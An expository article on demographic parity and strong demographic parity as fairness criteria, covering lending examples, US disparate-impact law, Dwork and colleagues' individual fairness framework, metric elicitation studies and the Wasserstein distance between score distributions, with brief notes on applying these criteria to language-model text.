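# Demographic parity and strong demographic parity as fairness criteria for text generation

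## What is demographic parity, and what does a reader need to know first?

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions. A system satisfies it when its decisions are statistically independent of a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as gender or race that should not affect the outcome. For example, a bank satisfies it by approving the same share of loan applicants in every group. Machine learning researchers developed the criterion for programs that sort people into classes, and others later applied it to language models. The most common alternative name is "statistical parity", and *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) also lists "equal acceptance rate" and "independence".

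### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes. Given a loan application, it might predict either "will repay" or "will default", and the bank approves or refuses accordingly. Many classifiers first compute a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment, and then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

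Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, write $S$ for the score, $\tau$ for the threshold and $A$ for the sensitive attribute. The prediction $\hat{Y}$ equals 1 if $S > \tau$ and 0 otherwise. Demographic parity is then the condition

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$. The left side is the approval rate within group $a$, the right side the rate within group $b$. Since there are only two outcomes, equal approval rates imply equal refusal rates, so learning an applicant's group is no help in guessing the decision. This is what independence of $\hat{Y}$ and $A$ means, and for a binary decision the two formulations are equivalent.

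Demographic parity holds or fails at a particular threshold, so a bank that moves its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 may gain or lose it. Jiang and colleagues therefore also define strong demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group.

A bank generally can't achieve parity by deleting the sensitive attribute from its data, because other features carry the same information. A postcode can stand in for race, and a first name for gender. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings and reject this approach, "fairness through unawareness", because of them.

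### A lending example

Suppose that 100 people from group $a$ and 100 from group $b$ apply for a loan. The bank approves 60 from group $a$ and 30 from group $b$. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so the bank violates demographic parity. The gap between the rates is the demographic disparity, and there are two usual ways to express it:

$$\text{difference} = 0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.50$$

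Parity corresponds to a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. Away from parity, the two measures can give very different impressions. If a stricter bank approved 6 of 100 applicants from one group and 3 of 100 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.50 but the difference would shrink to 0.03. The ratio also depends on whether we count approvals or refusals. If a generous bank approves 98 of 100 applicants from one group and 96 of 100 from the other, the ratio of approvals is about 0.98, but the ratio of refusals is 0.50, because the bank refuses 2 people in one group and 4 in the other. The difference is 0.02 either way. The choice to report only one measure matters most when the outcome is rare.

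If these 200 applicants are a random sample of a larger pool, the difference of 0.30 is also subject to sampling noise, with a standard error of roughly 0.07. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce one of 0.05.

The bank would achieve parity equally well by approving 60 people in each group, or 45, or 30, or none. The formula also does not restrict which people in a group get the money, a weakness that critics of the criterion have emphasized.

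### Origins in discrimination law

Judging a procedure by the success rates of different groups is older than machine learning. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the consequences were enough. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional.

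In 1978 four federal agencies set a numerical threshold for adverse impact in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the lending example were a hiring round, its ratio of 0.50 would be well below that threshold, and the employer would need to select at least 48 people from group $b$ to reach 0.80. The rule is a guide for enforcement, and smaller gaps can still count as adverse impact if they are significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

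In computer science, Calders and colleagues (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, studied training data in which the label depends on a sensitive attribute in an undesirable way. A classifier that learns from such data will reproduce the dependency, so they sought an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. This constraint is demographic parity, although the paper's title uses the term "independency". They proposed and tested two solutions.

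The explicit bridge to the law came with Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, who wrote a generalization of the four-fifths rule as a formula. A data set has disparate impact if

$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{minority})}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{majority})} \le 0.8$$

This is looser than demographic parity. As Hardt and colleagues point out, it compares the rates as a ratio and allows the minority to do better by any amount.

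Feldman and colleagues also showed how unequal rates relate to independence. Someone who sees only the bank's decisions could try to guess each applicant's group by choosing $a$ for every approval and $b$ for every refusal. In the lending example, these guesses are wrong for the 40 refused applicants in group $a$ and the 30 approved ones in group $b$, an average error of 35 percent. With this rule, the average error is always $(1-D)/2$, where $D$ is the difference in approval rates. At parity it is 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin, so the decisions give no information about the group. They used this link to build an audit. If some program can predict the group from the features with an average error of at most $1/2 - \beta/8$, where $\beta$ is the selection rate in the minority group, then a decision rule that uses those features could have disparate impact. In the example, this threshold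 is about 46 percent. The auditor needs the data but not the bank's algorithm.

Disparate impact law has always involved more than comparing rates, which is the only part of it that the demographic parity formula includes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the US statute on employment discrimination, a plaintiff must identify the particular practice that causes the gap. The employer can then defend that practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can answer with an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

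The legal doctrine is also being challenged. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated June 9, that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid unequal results. The opinion cites New Haven, which declined to use the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was discrimination. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review,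 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Lending rules have changed in the same direction. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. The bureau argued that this act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit the test, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

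If the bank reaches parity by lowering the threshold for group $b$ only, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions. This is in tension with individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar individuals similarly. The Justice Department's complaint is the legal counterpart of this objection.

### Criteria that need a correct answer

Demographic parity depends only on the decisions and each applicant's group. Two rival criteria, equalized odds and calibration, also depend on the true outcome, which here is whether each applicant would repay. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Calibration requires that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues,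 2024) uses a simpler version for yes-or-no decisions, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group.

Knowing the true outcomes can change the verdict. Suppose the 60 and 30 people whom the bank approved are exactly those who would repay. The bank has then made no mistakes, and it satisfies both equalized odds and calibration while missing parity by 0.30. Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome correlates with the group. Feldman and colleagues offer a counterargument in passing: if a classifier owes its accuracy to past discriminatory decisions, losing some of that accuracy may be the desired result. This argument is stronger when the label records someone's earlier judgment, such as whom a manager hired, than when it records whether a loan was repaid, though past discrimination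 may also have affected who is able to repay.

The true outcome is often unavailable. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The problem is worse for generated text, because there is usually no correct text to check it against. Demographic parity is the only one of the three criteria that doesn't need a true outcome or correct answer, which largely explains why researchers could apply it to language models. However, Anthis and colleagues remark that hardly anyone thinks zero disparity is enough for fairness.

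### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The text the user supplies is called the prompt. Given the prompt "The new neighbour knocked on the door and", a model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "asked", 0.2 to "smiled" and 0.1 to "waited", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-text marker or the text reaches a length limit.

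The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "asked" has a probability of 0.3, and "for" has a probability of 0.5 once "asked" is in place, then the continuation begins "asked for" with a probability of 0.15. In general, for a prompt $x$ and tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

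A prompt determines a probability distribution over continuations, and any text a user sees is one draw from it. The same prompt can produce a cheerful paragraph one time and a gloomy one the next. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely tokens. Chat assistants work the same way, but their additional training changes the probabilities.

One text about each group is weak evidence of how a model treats the groups. To learn whether a model writes differently about women and men, a researcher has to sample many continuations of each prompt and compare the two sets, much as one would compare 100 loan decisions for women with 100 for men.

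### Text without a decision

Sometimes a language model does give a decision, as when an employer has it read a résumé and answer yes or no. Demographic parity can then be checked the same way as in lending, by counting the yeses in each group and comparing the rates. Anthis and colleagues cite studies of this kind, including one that asked a model for yes-or-no advice while varying the user's stated gender.

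Most generated text, such as a story about a nurse or a biography, contains no decision to approve or refuse someone, so there is no $\hat{Y}$ to count. Applying independence to the text itself would require each possible continuation to have the same probability whichever group the prompt names. Stories about women could then use "she" no more often than stories about men. Researchers also couldn't check this condition by counting continuations. Even two plausible tokens at each of 50 steps allow about $10^{15}$ different paragraphs, so a researcher who samples a few hundred may never see the same one twice.

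"Group" also means something different in text generation. A loan applicant belongs to a group and is directly affected by a refusal, but in a generated story the group is a word in the prompt, and the character it describes may not be a real person. The bank's applicants are an existing population, whereas someone has to write the prompts, and a different set of prompts may produce a different gap between groups.

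To compute something like an approval rate for generated text, a researcher has to choose a property, such as how positive the text sounds, and find a program that scores each text for it. The researcher also has to set a threshold for which scores count as positive. In lending, the threshold follows from the bank's need to decide who gets a loan, but nothing comparable determines what score makes a paragraph about a nurse "positive", or whether positivity is the right property to measure.

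## What did Dwork and colleagues show about parity and similar treatment?

Demographic parity constrains how many people in each group get a loan, for example, but not which ones. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) instead built their framework on individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, and worked out when it also produces demographic parity. They use parity mainly as a contrast, and give three cases in which it holds but the treatment is still "blatantly unfair".

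### Similar people, similar chances

In this framework a classifier is a randomized map $M$ from individuals to probability distributions over outcomes. For a bank with two outcomes, $M(x)$ comes down to one number, the probability of approving applicant $x$, and the bank draws its decision at random with that probability. The other ingredient is a similarity metric $d$, which gives every pair of applicants a distance $d(x,y)$. The metric belongs to a particular task, since two people can be almost interchangeable as borrowers and very different as candidates for a nursing job. The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair,

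$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The difference in treatment can't exceed the difference between the people. A common choice for $D$ is the total variation distance,

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o} |P(o)-Q(o)|$$

which sums over the outcomes $o$. With two outcomes it is simply the difference between the approval probabilities. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one family is less wealthy, which the metric ignores. Their distance is 0.01. If the classifier admits one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7, the gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

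Random decisions let the probability of approval rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a fixed cut-off. With such a jump, applicants just above and just below the cut-off are treated as differently as possible, so the condition fails unless the metric places these nearly identical people at the maximum distance. However, randomness means that two identical applicants can still get different decisions, because only their chances are equal.

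Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two applicants' probabilities of the same outcome. At a distance of 0.1, total variation allows one applicant a 2 percent chance of approval and another 12 percent, while the ratio measure allows the chances to differ by a factor of at most about 1.1. The ratio measure comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing much about any one person's data.

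Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. To choose among them, the bank supplies a loss function $L(x,o)$, the cost to it of giving outcome $o$ to person $x$, and then solves

$$\min_M \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim M(x)}\, L(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(M(x),M(y)) \le d(x,y) \ \text{ for all } x,y$$

For both measures of $D$, the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

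Suppose two applicants are 0.3 apart under the metric, so their approval probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ can differ by at most 0.3. The bank loses 1 if it refuses the first, who is a good risk, and 2 if it approves the second, who is a bad one. It minimizes its expected loss, $(1-p_1) + 2p_2$, by setting $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0$. The metric limits only the gap between the probabilities, so how high they are depends on the bank's losses. If the bank lost 3 instead of 1 by refusing the good risk, the solution would be $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.7$.

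One of Fleisher's objections relies on that freedom. A system that rejects every college applicant treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who would have done well can rightly call it unfair. He concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness, so it can't define fairness.

The framework allows for a bank that can't be trusted. A separate data owner applies $M$, and the bank, as the "vendor", sees only the outcome. In the paper's example, an advertising network sorts visitors to a website into 66 categories, and a credit card company uses the category to decide which card to offer. If the sorting satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so does any decision based on the category alone, but the guarantee doesn't cover decisions that also use other information about the visitor. In general, if $M$ satisfies the condition, so does $f \circ M$ for any function $f$ of the outcome,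 random or not. This post-processing property holds because $f$ receives only the outcome, so it can't separate two people any better than their outcomes already do. The outcome could also be a generated text, with $f$ as the program that scores it.

### Three cases where parity isn't enough

Write $M_a$ for the average of $M(x)$ over the members of group $a$, which for a bank is the group's approval rate. A classifier satisfies statistical parity between groups $a$ and $b$ up to bias $\epsilon$ if

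$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(M_a, M_b) \le \epsilon$$

With two outcomes, the left side is the demographic disparity, so the bank from the lending example, with its rates of 0.60 and 0.30, satisfies parity up to a bias of 0.30. Proposition 3.1 in the paper lists two consequences for every set of outcomes $O$:

$$|P(M(x) \in O \mid x \in a) - P(M(x) \in O \mid x \in b)| \le \epsilon$$

$$|P(x \in a \mid M(x) \in O) - P(x \in b \mid M(x) \in O)| \le \epsilon$$

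The first inequality follows directly from the definition. Members of both groups are about equally likely to get any given kind of outcome.

The second inequality concerns guessing the group from the outcome, and it is false as printed. Suppose group $b$ makes up 10 percent of the applicants and group $a$ the other 90. Under exact parity the approved applicants split the same way, so the gap is 0.8 even though $\epsilon$ is 0. The bound can also fail with equal group sizes if the outcome is rare. Approval rates of 2 and 1 percent give an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, but two thirds of the approved applicants come from one group, so the gap is one third. The weaker statement that Dwork and colleagues draw from the proposition is correct if parity is exact, because the outcome then provides no information about a person's group beyond the group sizes.

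Dwork and colleagues count this as an advantage because it neutralizes redundant encodings of group membership, such as postcodes. Their three cases show that parity guarantees little to individuals within a group.

In the first example, which they call reduced utility, a minority's culture steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent but knows only the majority's pattern recruits from finance. It can hire at equal rates from both groups and still select the less talented members of the minority. The employer intends no harm, but makes this mistake because it ignores group membership.

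In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of the minority at the required rate, then cites their poor results to justify passing over the group later. In a milder version, which Dwork and colleagues heard about from a legal scholar, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, but the firm takes little care to invite the strongest ones. Even choosing minority candidates at random would build up a bad record for the group.

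Subset targeting works because parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups. Suppose an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of the minority and the majority, but chooses minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are not. Exposure satisfies parity, but almost everyone who clicks belongs to the minority, so the advertiser can infer a user's group from a click. The paper also describes an advertiser that wants to reach people with AIDS, which could satisfy parity between HIV-positive people and everyone else but, among HIV-positive people, show the ad mostly to those with AIDS.

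The Lipschitz condition works well against the self-fulfilling prophecy. If the metric places a qualified minority candidate close to qualified majority candidates, the firm has to give them similar chances. The condition helps with reduced utility only if whoever builds the metric knows that a minority engineer corresponds to a majority financier. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether it would protect against targeting.

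The two criteria also differ in what it takes to prove a violation. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of an individual fairness notion should produce finite evidence of unfairness. The Lipschitz condition meets this standard, because two applicants, their distance and their approval probabilities are enough to show a violation. A pair of applicants is not enough to show a violation of demographic parity, because it can't establish that two large groups have different approval rates.

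### When similar treatment implies parity

A classifier that treats similar people similarly can still approve one group more often than another. How much more depends on how different the groups are under the metric, and the relevant measure is the earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Think of each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible applicant profiles. The distance is the least average distance that the earth in one pile has to travel to take the shape of the other:

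$$d_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,b) = \min_{h} \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\, d(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y) \ge 0$ is the share of group $a$ that moves from profile $x$ to profile $y$. The shares leaving each profile must add up to group $a$'s share there, and the shares arriving must add up to group $b$'s. Dwork and colleagues compare how people in the two groups are distributed across profiles, while later work mostly compares distributions of scores this way.

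Now let $\mathrm{bias}(a,b)$ be the largest difference in approval rates that any classifier can have while satisfying the Lipschitz condition with total variation distance. Theorem 3.3 states that

$$\mathrm{bias}(a,b) \le d_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,b)$$

with equality if no two people are more than 1 apart. Extra outcomes don't allow a larger violation, because one can merge them into two: those that are more common in group $a$, and the rest.

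Suppose there are three credit profiles. Weak and middling applicants are 0.2 apart, middling and strong ones 0.3, and weak and strong ones 0.5.

| Profile | Share of group $a$ | Share of group $b$ | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Middling | 30% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Strong | 50% | 20% | 0.7 |

Turning group $a$ into group $b$ requires moving 30 percent of the members of group $a$ from strong to weak, a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. The approval probabilities in the last column differ by as much as the condition allows for every pair of profiles. They produce approval rates of 0.51 in group $a$ and 0.36 in group $b$. The difference of 0.15 is the largest that any classifier satisfying the condition can produce.

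The theorem limits the difference between the two rates but not their ratio, which is about 0.71 in this example. If the bank lowered all three probabilities by 0.2, the rates would be 0.31 and 0.16. The difference would still be 0.15, but the ratio would fall to about 0.52. A bank could therefore satisfy individual fairness with this metric and have a ratio well below four-fifths.

One half of the proof is short. The earthmover distance comes from pairing members of the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. In the example, 70 percent of group $a$ is paired with identical members of group $b$, and each remaining pair contains one strong applicant and one weak one. Within each pair, the approval probabilities differ by at most the distance between the two people. Averaging over all pairs shows that the groups' approval rates differ by at most the earthmover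 distance.

For the other half, Dwork and colleagues write the search for the most biased classifier as a linear program. Every linear program has a "dual", a second problem with the same optimal value, and here the dual is the earth-moving problem. The solution assigns each profile a number. Any two profiles' numbers differ by at most the distance between the profiles, but the numbers need not be probabilities. Shifting them all so that the smallest is 0 doesn't change the gap between the groups. If no distance exceeds 1, the largest number is then at most 1, so they are all valid probabilities. With larger distances, equality can fail. For example, if each group sits at a single point and the two points are 3 apart, the earthmover distance is 3, but approval rates can't differ by more than 1. For the stricter ratio measure, Dwork and colleagues prove only the upper bound and leave the exact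 answer open.

So if the groups are nearly alike under the metric, the condition guarantees approximate parity. If they are far apart, it permits a large disparity without requiring one. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, extended this link to continuous predictions. He showed that a small Wasserstein distance between the groups also keeps an individually fair predictor's average error similar in both. He then trained a network on law school data to represent students in a way that brings the groups closer together. With the strongest setting, the largest gap between the groups at any threshold fell from 0.296 to 0.048, while the overall error rose only from 0.034 to 0.035. The gap varied a good deal over the five runs, with a spread of 0.059.

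### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues next ask what to do when the groups are far apart and society wants parity anyway. In their example, a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and the metric splits everyone into two clusters by something like a credit score. The numbers below are for a population of 1,000.

| Cluster | Minority (group $b$) | Majority (group $a$) |
|---|---|---|
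| Lower scores | 90 | 90 |
| Higher scores | 10 | 810 |

People within a cluster are almost identical under the metric, and the clusters are very far apart. The Lipschitz condition therefore allows a lender to show the better loan offer only to the higher cluster, which contains 10 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority. A hostile lender could replace the other offer with an insulting one and still satisfy the condition, driving away 90 percent of the minority but only 10 percent of the majority.

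Simply adding parity to the condition leaves the lender with almost no options. If the lower cluster sees the better offer with probability $p$ and the higher cluster with probability $q$, parity requires $0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q$, which holds only if $p = q$. Everyone then has the same chance of seeing the better offer, so the lender can't use the credit score.

Dwork and colleagues' alternative keeps parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxes it between the groups. They first assign each minority member a random counterpart in the majority, so that the minority as a whole is spread evenly over the majority. Among all assignments that treat similar minority members similarly, they pick the one with the smallest average distance between minority members and their counterparts. They then run the linear program on the majority alone, with a loss function that also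 includes the lender's losses on the minority members assigned to each person. Every minority member gets the same treatment as their counterpart.

If the clusters are exactly 1 apart and the members of each are identical, the 10 minority members with higher scores get counterparts with higher scores, and each of the other 90 has an 8/9 chance of getting one. If the lender still shows the better offer only to the higher cluster within the majority, the offer now reaches 90 percent of each group. A minority member with a lower score sees it with probability 8/9, while a majority member with the same score never does.

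Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on this unequal treatment. Each minority member is assigned the largest amount by which the Lipschitz condition fails against anyone in the majority. The average of these amounts is at most the average distance in the first step, and in the example both are 0.8. Unlike dropping all constraints between the groups, the method still uses the distances between them, so a lender can't fill its quota with the wrong members of the minority.

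Another option is to change the metric until the condition implies parity. This fits the view that test scores and credit histories understate the potential of people who had less access to resources, and that the strongest members of the minority are therefore similar to the strongest members of the majority. The paper leaves overlapping groups, such as those defined by both race and gender, to future work.

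### Who supplies the metric?

This approach requires a metric that specifies how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and usually nobody has written one down. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, calls this the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice. Dwork and colleagues had already named the metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They noted that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores or the formulas by which colleges combine grades and test results, and argued that these should be public and open to dispute. They suggested that a regulator could impose a metric or a civil rights organization could propose one. Where the truth is unknown, they would accept society's best approximation. They expected machine learning to help set distances between people in the same group, but thought human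 judgment would be necessary for people in different groups.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A credit score predicts repayment, and the dispute is over whether people with equal scores should count as similar. Fleisher illustrates this with a college that treats a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Individual fairness can organize moral judgments but not replace them, because someone has to decide that this correction is fair before writing it into the metric.

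He also argues that some metrics can't exist. A committee might be undecided between two applicants and remain undecided after one of them raises her score by 20 points. If being undecided means that both are equally far from the ideal student, the improved applicant must be closer to the ideal than before and also exactly as far from it as before. This argument seems weaker to the extent that a committee can be undecided between applicants at slightly different distances. The Lipschitz condition only caps differences in treatment, so it doesn't require the metric to break ties.

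Ilvento proposed getting the metric from a human "fairness arbiter". People find it hard to put a number on how similar two applicants are, but easier to say whether applicant $x$ is more like $y$ or $z$. Her method picks a reference person $r$ and uses such comparisons to rank everyone by their distance from $r$, so the arbiter has to give only a few numerical answers to set the scale. It then estimates the distance between $x$ and $y$ as $|d(r,x) - d(r,y)|$, which is never more than the true distance. Underestimates are safe because they make the Lipschitz condition stricter, but they can be too low to be useful. For example, two very different people who are equally far from $r$ get a distance of 0, so the method combines several reference people. The basic method assumes one consistent arbiter, or several who always agree, and that none has explicit biases.

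Later methods can recover a metric even when some comparisons are wrong, as Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) do in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. Classifiers they trained with the estimated metric had fairness scores that differed by less than 1 percent under the true metric. However, the "true" metrics were random matrices and a program simulated the answers, so the experiments test the algorithm but don't show whether people have a consistent metric to recover.

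The studies with real people are small, and most use data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

- Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, had 20 people who reported having served on a jury rate the risk of 200 defendants. The learned metrics predicted relative similarity much better than plain geometric distance between the defendants' features. But the participants judged risk, and the study assumes that such judgments encode what they consider fair.
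- Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, gave up on a metric and asked 43 people which of two defendants should be treated at least as well as the other, or whether both should be treated alike. The participants' ideas of fairness varied a great deal, as did the cost in accuracy of satisfying them.
- Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten annotators judge the similarity of 500 pairs of defendants in each of two populations. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

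More answers would reduce random error, but as Fleisher points out, they won't remove a bias that most arbiters share. When arbiters disagree, someone also has to choose whose judgments count. Shah treats combining the rules of different communities as a further normative choice.

Shah's experiments also show that the condition can mean little when it applies to scores instead of chances. One predictor gave similar defendants scores that were too far apart in 22 percent of the sampled pairs. Shrinking all its scores toward 0.5 by a factor of ten removed every observed violation. At a threshold of 0.5, each defendant still got the same decision, and accuracy stayed at 68 percent, although the scores became worse estimates of risk. The post-processing property does not guarantee similar decisions here, because it covers the probabilities of outcomes, and a threshold can turn a tiny gap between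 two fixed scores into opposite decisions.

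## Why compare whole score distributions instead of one threshold?

Suppose a classifier gives half of the applicants in group $a$ a score of 0.4 and the other half 0.6. In group $b$, half score 0.1 and half 0.9, so both groups have a mean score of 0.5. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If the bank changes its threshold to 0.3 or 0.7, it still approves half of group $b$, but it approves everyone in group $a$ at 0.3 and nobody in group $a$ at 0.7.

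Jiang and colleagues proposed strong demographic parity to exclude cases like this one. Write $S_a$ for the score of a random member of group $a$, and $p_{S_a}$ for its distribution. The criterion is

$$p_{S_a} = p_{S_b}$$

for every pair of groups. The score is then independent of the sensitive attribute, and so is any decision that depends only on the score. Demographic parity therefore holds at every threshold. The reverse is also true, because equal approval rates at every threshold imply equal distributions.

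A bank has reasons to care about thresholds it doesn't currently use. It may become stricter in a recession, or sell its scores to a lender with a different threshold. *AdapFair* (2024) also points out that a small adjustment to a threshold can change the outcome for many people near it, and that a threshold that gives parity in one data set may not give it in another.

Approval rates are also awkward to optimize because they change in jumps as scores cross the threshold, so researchers often required equal mean scores instead. The classifier in the example already meets that requirement.

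### The average gap over all thresholds

Jiang and colleagues measure the distance from strong parity with the Wasserstein-1 distance. Dwork and colleagues had used it to compare groups of people, but here it compares two distributions of scores, and the distance between two scores is simply their difference. In the example, the cheapest way to turn group $a$'s distribution into group $b$'s is to move the half at 0.4 down to 0.1 and the half at 0.6 up to 0.9. Both halves move by 0.3, so

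$$W_1 = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$$

The same number comes from going through the thresholds.

| Threshold | Approval rate, group $a$ | Approval rate, group $b$ | Disparity | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.1 |

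The average disparity, weighted by the width of each range, is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. This is no coincidence. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$W_1(p_{S_a}, p_{S_b}) = \int_0^1 \left|P(S_a > \tau) - P(S_b > \tau)\right| d\tau$$

The right side is the demographic disparity at a threshold $\tau$, averaged over thresholds drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The identity follows in four steps.

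1. Take one applicant from each group, with scores $s$ and $t$. A threshold separates them, approving one and refusing the other, when it lies between $s$ and $t$. The share of thresholds that separate them is therefore $|s-t|$.
2. Now pair up all the members of the two groups in any way. The average distance within pairs equals the share of pairs that a threshold separates, averaged over all thresholds.
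3. That share can't be smaller than the disparity. If 70 percent of group $a$ and 50 percent of group $b$ score above a threshold, then in at least 20 percent of pairs only the member of group $a$ does. So no pairing has an average distance below the average disparity.
4. Pairing people by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, reaches this minimum. At the same threshold, the top 70 percent of group $a$ have the top 70 percent of group $b$ as partners, who include everyone in group $b$ above the threshold. The threshold separates exactly 20 percent of pairs.

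The Wasserstein-1 distance is defined as the smallest average distance that any pairing can achieve, which completes the proof. Jiang and colleagues prove the identity differently, by computing the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves once in horizontal slices and once in vertical ones. They assume that the curves are smooth and invertible, which excludes the jumps in the opening example, whereas the pairing argument allows them.

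The distance is also the expected share of decisions that change when the bank replaces each score in group $a$ with the score of that person's partner in group $b$ and picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1. An applicant whose score moves from 0.4 to 0.1 loses the loan if the threshold lies between these scores, which happens 30 percent of the time. One whose score moves from 0.6 to 0.9 gains the loan with the same probability. On average, 30 percent of decisions in group $a$ change, although none would change at a threshold of 0.5.

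Removing the absolute value from the integral gives the difference between the mean scores. In the example, group $a$ does better at low thresholds and group $b$ does better by the same amount at high ones, so the gaps cancel and the means are equal. If one group is ahead at every threshold, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the difference in means. If scores can only be 0 or 1, the distance equals the ordinary disparity. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves this special case for a broader family of measures.

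Giving all thresholds equal weight is a choice, and it counts thresholds that may never be used. A bank that always keeps its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 would never cause a disparity in the example, even though the distance is 0.3. Unless it is exactly 0, the distance also depends on the scale of the scores, as do the violations in Shah's experiments. Shrinking the example's scores toward 0.5 by a factor of ten reduces the distance to 0.03 without changing any decision at a threshold of 0.5.

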